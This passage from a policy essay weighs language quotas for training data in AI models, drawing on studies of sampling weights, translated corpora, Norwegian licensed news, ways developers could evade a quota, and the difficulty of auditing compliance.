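$$p_i = \frac{n_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j n_j^{\alpha}}.$$

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 billion tokens of English and 10 billion of Danish, and the run lasts for one trillion tokens:

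| Power $\alpha$ | Danish share | Passes over the Danish text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (natural shares) | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 3.8% | 3.8 |
| 0.3 | 20.1% | 20 |
| 0 (equal shares) | 50% | 50 |

Some developers still sample each language in proportion to its share of the available text raised to the power of 0.3. English then makes up 19 per cent of the training text in a 12-language mix, 10 per cent with 50 languages and 6 per cent with 200, according to *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026). A 30 per cent quota would give one national language a larger share than English has even in the 12-language mix. If four countries each demanded 30 per cent for their own language, the quotas would total 120 per cent and no single model could comply. The developer would have to build separate models or leave some of the markets.

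Raising a small language's share of the training data makes the model worse at other languages. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) compared powers of about 0.7 and 0.3, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Moving to the lower power improved the small language's perplexity from 3.55 to 3.22 but worsened that of all four large languages, in one case from 7.47 to 8.42. The team cared more about the large languages and decided not to raise the small languages' share, which is the sort of decision a quota would overrule.

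A quota for other languages may weaken a model's English even if the developer protects English's share of the data. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, English made up 40 per cent of the text in one set of runs. The models scored about 49 to 50 per cent on benchmarks when the other languages had their natural proportions, and 42 to 44 per cent when the team raised the shares of the small ones. But the two groups predicted English text almost equally well, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

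A developer can avoid the losses by training a bigger model on more text. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) estimates from 774 training runs that covering four times as many languages with no loss in the existing ones takes 2.74 times as much training text and 1.4 times as many parameters. Together, these increases require nearly four times as much computing power.

### Translated and synthetic text

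When native text runs out, translation can supply almost any amount. Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSynt/MT*, translated about 155 million English web documents into 36 languages, producing 4.8 trillion tokens. The result has 182 times as much Maltese and 153 times as much Irish as the native collection they compared it with. A developer could meet 36 national quotas with translations of the same documents. But an American's argument about gun control is still an American's argument in Maltese, and Idahl and colleagues warn that the names, idioms and cultural knowledge in the translations remain English.

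On standard tests, models trained on the translations scored about 15 per cent higher, averaged over five languages, than models trained on the same amount of native web text. But the English originals had ranked highest in a quality filter, which may explain the whole gain. On tests of Norwegian idioms and on quiz questions from Norway's public broadcaster, the models trained on native text stayed ahead throughout training.

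Combining translated and native text looks promising. In *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025), Indonesian and Tamil models trained on translations and then on native text often beat models trained on native text alone. Tasks that depend on culture, such as spotting toxic language, needed more native text. Neither study measured political stances, so the Maltese gun-control argument remains an untested concern.

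A developer can also have a model write new text in the national language. The values then come from that model and from whoever wrote its instructions, and text that looks harmless may pass them on. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a particular animal and then had it paraphrase unrelated sentences. A second copy fine-tuned on the paraphrases picked up the preference, even when the sentences expressed dislike of the animal.

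The teacher and student in that experiment were the same model, which limits what follows from it. But Tang and Anand (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that preferences also passed between models with different corpora, sizes and architectures, through lists of numbers alone. This may not hold for political positions, such as a view on pensions, as it does for a fondness for dolphins. Still, a regulator can't assume that a foreign model adds nothing when it rewrites domestic newspapers.

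### Archives and licensed news

Digitised archives and licensed news are genuinely local, and Norway has measured how much such material improves a model. Its Ministry of Culture wanted evidence for a scheme to pay authors, so the National Library and two universities trained a series of models with 7 billion parameters. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes one model trained on a mainly Norwegian corpus of 40 billion words that excluded publishers' protected books and newspapers, and another trained on 82 billion words that included them. After the same number of training steps, the second model scored 6.7 per cent higher on average over 28 tasks.

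The team then gave copies of the first model 10,000 more steps on particular kinds of text:

| Added text | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.5% |
| Newspapers | +6.4% |
| Nonfiction books | +3.2% |
| Fiction | −1.4% |

Some of each gain may come from the extra training steps, which the original model did not have. The model trained on fiction got worse despite them, though it wrote more varied prose. So a government that wants a more capable model should probably license newspapers before novels.

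The tests covered skills such as summarising and translating, and some forms of bias, but not political positions. Archive text reflects the outlook of the people who could get published at the time, and licensed news reflects the editorial line of whichever publishers sign. Signing them up may be slow. After the Norwegian results came out, some rights holders demanded that their agreements be reinterpreted, and the team could not release the models as planned. If a quota takes effect before such disputes are settled, publishers can charge what they like, and state outlets that give their text away gain an advantage.

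### Ways round a quota

The unit of counting offers the easiest way out. A developer can satisfy a count of documents with very short pages, and a count of tokens depends on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, ran 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights through seven tokenisers in 31 languages. The Amharic version took 6.8 times as many tokens as the English one with OpenAI's 2024 tokeniser, and 3.8 times as many with Qwen 2.5's. With OpenAI's, a corpus that is 30 per cent Amharic by tokens is only about 6 per cent Amharic by content. So the worse a tokeniser handles a language, the easier the quota becomes. (Counting words would avoid this, but Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between them.)

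A developer who wants to leave a model's politics alone can fill the quota with apolitical local pages, such as recipes and football reports. That would slightly reduce the share of political text but would not change the balance between left and right.

Foreign weights are a bigger loophole. If the quota covers only the training that a company does itself, the company can take a foreign model trained on 15 trillion tokens, add 100 billion tokens of domestic text, and report a domestic share of 100 per cent. Over the model's whole history, the share is 0.7 per cent. Several Russian models started from Qwen's weights, and there are often good technical reasons to do this. For models with 2 billion parameters, Longpre's team found that continuing from an existing multilingual model gave better results than training from scratch until the new training reached 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending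 on the language, which is more text than many languages have.

Câmara argues that such a model inherits its knowledge, tokeniser, cultural associations and licence from the foreign model it was built on, whatever its label. He founded a company that is developing an alternative, and he overstates how much the original model determines opinions, since a few thousand preference pairs can reverse a stance. The Norwegian experiment supports a weaker version of his claim, because adding the publishers' text made very little difference when the team started from the weights of Mistral 7B instead of from scratch.

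Even if the law also covers inherited weights, a company can evade it by training a new model on a foreign model's answers. The new model has no foreign weights, but it can pick up some of the foreign model's leanings, even through arithmetic problems, although the measured effect was small.

The developer can also meet the quota honestly and then undo its effect in post-training, perhaps by accident. Han and colleagues found a smaller version of the loss of local knowledge they had measured when they simply trained a Gemma model on about 6,000 English instructions and answers translated into six languages with Google Translate.

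### Checking compliance

An auditor with access to the data can check a language quota quite easily. About 8,100 passages of equal length, drawn at random from the text in the order the model processed it, are enough to estimate a 30 per cent share to within one point either way with 95 per cent confidence. The sample needs to come from the training run rather than the stored corpus, because the developer may have repeated some files and skipped others. Public summaries like those required in California and the EU can't replace this check, because neither jurisdiction requires developers to report the share of each language.

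The auditor also needs to know that the developer trained on the files it handed over. One option is to make the developer save copies of the model at regular intervals. The auditor could then pick two consecutive copies, repeat the training between them and check that the result nearly matches the later copy. At the price per calculation paid for GPT-1914, repeating 1 per cent of a training run like that of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 would cost about $29,000. This check would expose a false record of the training data, but it would miss translated pages counted as local text. It would also do little to help enforce a quota by country, because the best attempt so far could assign a country to only a quarter of documents.

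Without access to the data, the auditor has to look for clues in the model. The tokeniser is one, because it splits text into fewer tokens in the languages it was built for. In Câmara's test, the Chinese articles took fewer tokens than the English ones with the tokenisers of Qwen and DeepSeek, but 50% more with Mistral's. However, a developer can build the tokeniser on one data mix and train the model on another. The auditor can also learn little about sources from a tokeniser. When the Norwegian team built one with the publishers' text and one without, the average number of tokens per word differed by 0.0013.

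Asking a model to finish a known passage, as in the test with Chinese state phrases, can't show how much similar text it was trained on. Câmara includes a version of this test in his audit for buyers, along with asking the supplier which base model it used and comparing the supplier's answer with public files. He calls his tests qualitative instruments, not a certification.

An auditor who can see the probabilities a model assigns has a further test, because models usually predict text they have trained on better than similar text they haven't. Chai and Xiong found that this gap grew with the number of passes over the text, but almost disappeared when they repeated each block many times in a row before moving on. In that case, an auditor who relied on the gap would have missed text the model had certainly used. A page that appeared once among trillions of tokens presumably leaves an even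 fainter trace. With clues like these, an auditor might detect that a language is almost absent, but could hardly tell a share of 20 per cent from one of 30.

### What a quota can still do

Despite these problems, a modest quota could do some good. Companies have commercial reasons to neglect small languages, and Gamayun's developers did so even after seeing that they could improve the model's performance in them. A quota low enough to need no more than ten or so passes over the available text would force some improvement without much damage elsewhere. Training on native text also gives a model knowledge that translations don't, as the Norwegian quiz results show, and a model that can explain how a country's pension system works is more useful there, whatever its political leanings.

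The political case for a quota depends on the questions that post-training never covers, such as the one about merging two village schools. A quota could influence a model's answers to these questions if the added text contains local arguments about subjects like schools, and if what the model learns from them survives post-training. This is plausible but still needs a direct test.

Independence from foreign suppliers is a separate argument that doesn't depend on values. A supplier can set conditions on the use of its models, and it could stop releasing new weights. The licence for Llama 3.1, for example, requires anyone who distributes a model derived from it to put "Llama" at the start of the name. A country with a good corpus of its own can train a replacement if it has computers and engineers. But the corpus may itself depend on foreign suppliers. Two of the systems that Idahl and colleagues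 used for their translations derive from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen.

To serve any of these purposes, a quota would need tighter drafting than the Russian proposal had. It would have to measure the text processed in training in a unit that a bad tokeniser can't inflate, limit repetition, count translations separately, and include the training of any model the developer started from. The last condition would rule out building on most foreign weights, because their makers don't publish the data mix. Small domestic companies, which the law was meant to help, would probably suffer most.

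### Other ways to the same end

Governments have alternatives, and each gives the state some power over opinion:

| Instrument | What it changes | Main weakness | How a state could misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus quota | The text behind the base model | Hard to check and easy to undo | Fill it with a controlled press |
| Output test | Answers to the tested questions | Developers can train for the test | Write the reference answers |
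| Rule on post-training | The habits of the finished assistant | Filters and hidden instructions can override it | Dictate answers to developers |
| Public funding of corpora | The supply of local text | Developers may ignore the text | Choose what to digitise |

An output test measures what users get, so it works just as well on a model built on foreign weights or distilled from another model. But a model can learn to pass the test and still lean the other way in free text, as most of the models trained on right-wing manifestos did. A test also gives great influence to whoever sets it, even if it formally applies only to government purchases. Jernite, Chen and colleagues observe in *China's AI Policies* that a handful of companies control access to the leading American models, so federal pressure on one or two of them can spread through the whole industry.

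Rules on post-training would cover the stage where a small amount of data has the largest effect, and there is little enough of that data to inspect. Olmo 3 Think's preference training used 200,000 pairs of answers, and a small team could read all those that touch on politics. A government might only require developers to publish their political examples and the guidelines behind them, so that outsiders could argue about the choices. If it prescribed the examples instead, it would have more direct control over opinion than any other instrument in the table would give it.

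Public funding addresses the shortage of text, while a quota presupposes that enough text exists. Such funding isn't very expensive by industry standards. Idahl and colleagues used about 3.1 million processor-hours for the part of their translation done with large language models, which would cost roughly $6 million at the two dollars an hour paid for GPT-1914. Developers don't have to use the resulting text, but those who want their models to be better at Norwegian have a reason to.

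The danger of a funded corpus is that a ministry could pick its contents to steer models toward the government's priorities. According to Jernite and colleagues, Chinese state financing rewards projects that follow such priorities, while filing rules and internet clean-up campaigns shape both the training data and what models may answer, without the government having to single out a company.

Norway's National Library illustrates a safer way to choose texts. It holds digital copies of almost every book in Norwegian and about 85 per cent of the newspapers ever published in the country. It got most of them through legal deposit, which obliges publishers to hand over copies whatever their politics. If such a library also publishes a list of what it passes on to developers, an opposition newspaper can check whether its back issues are included.
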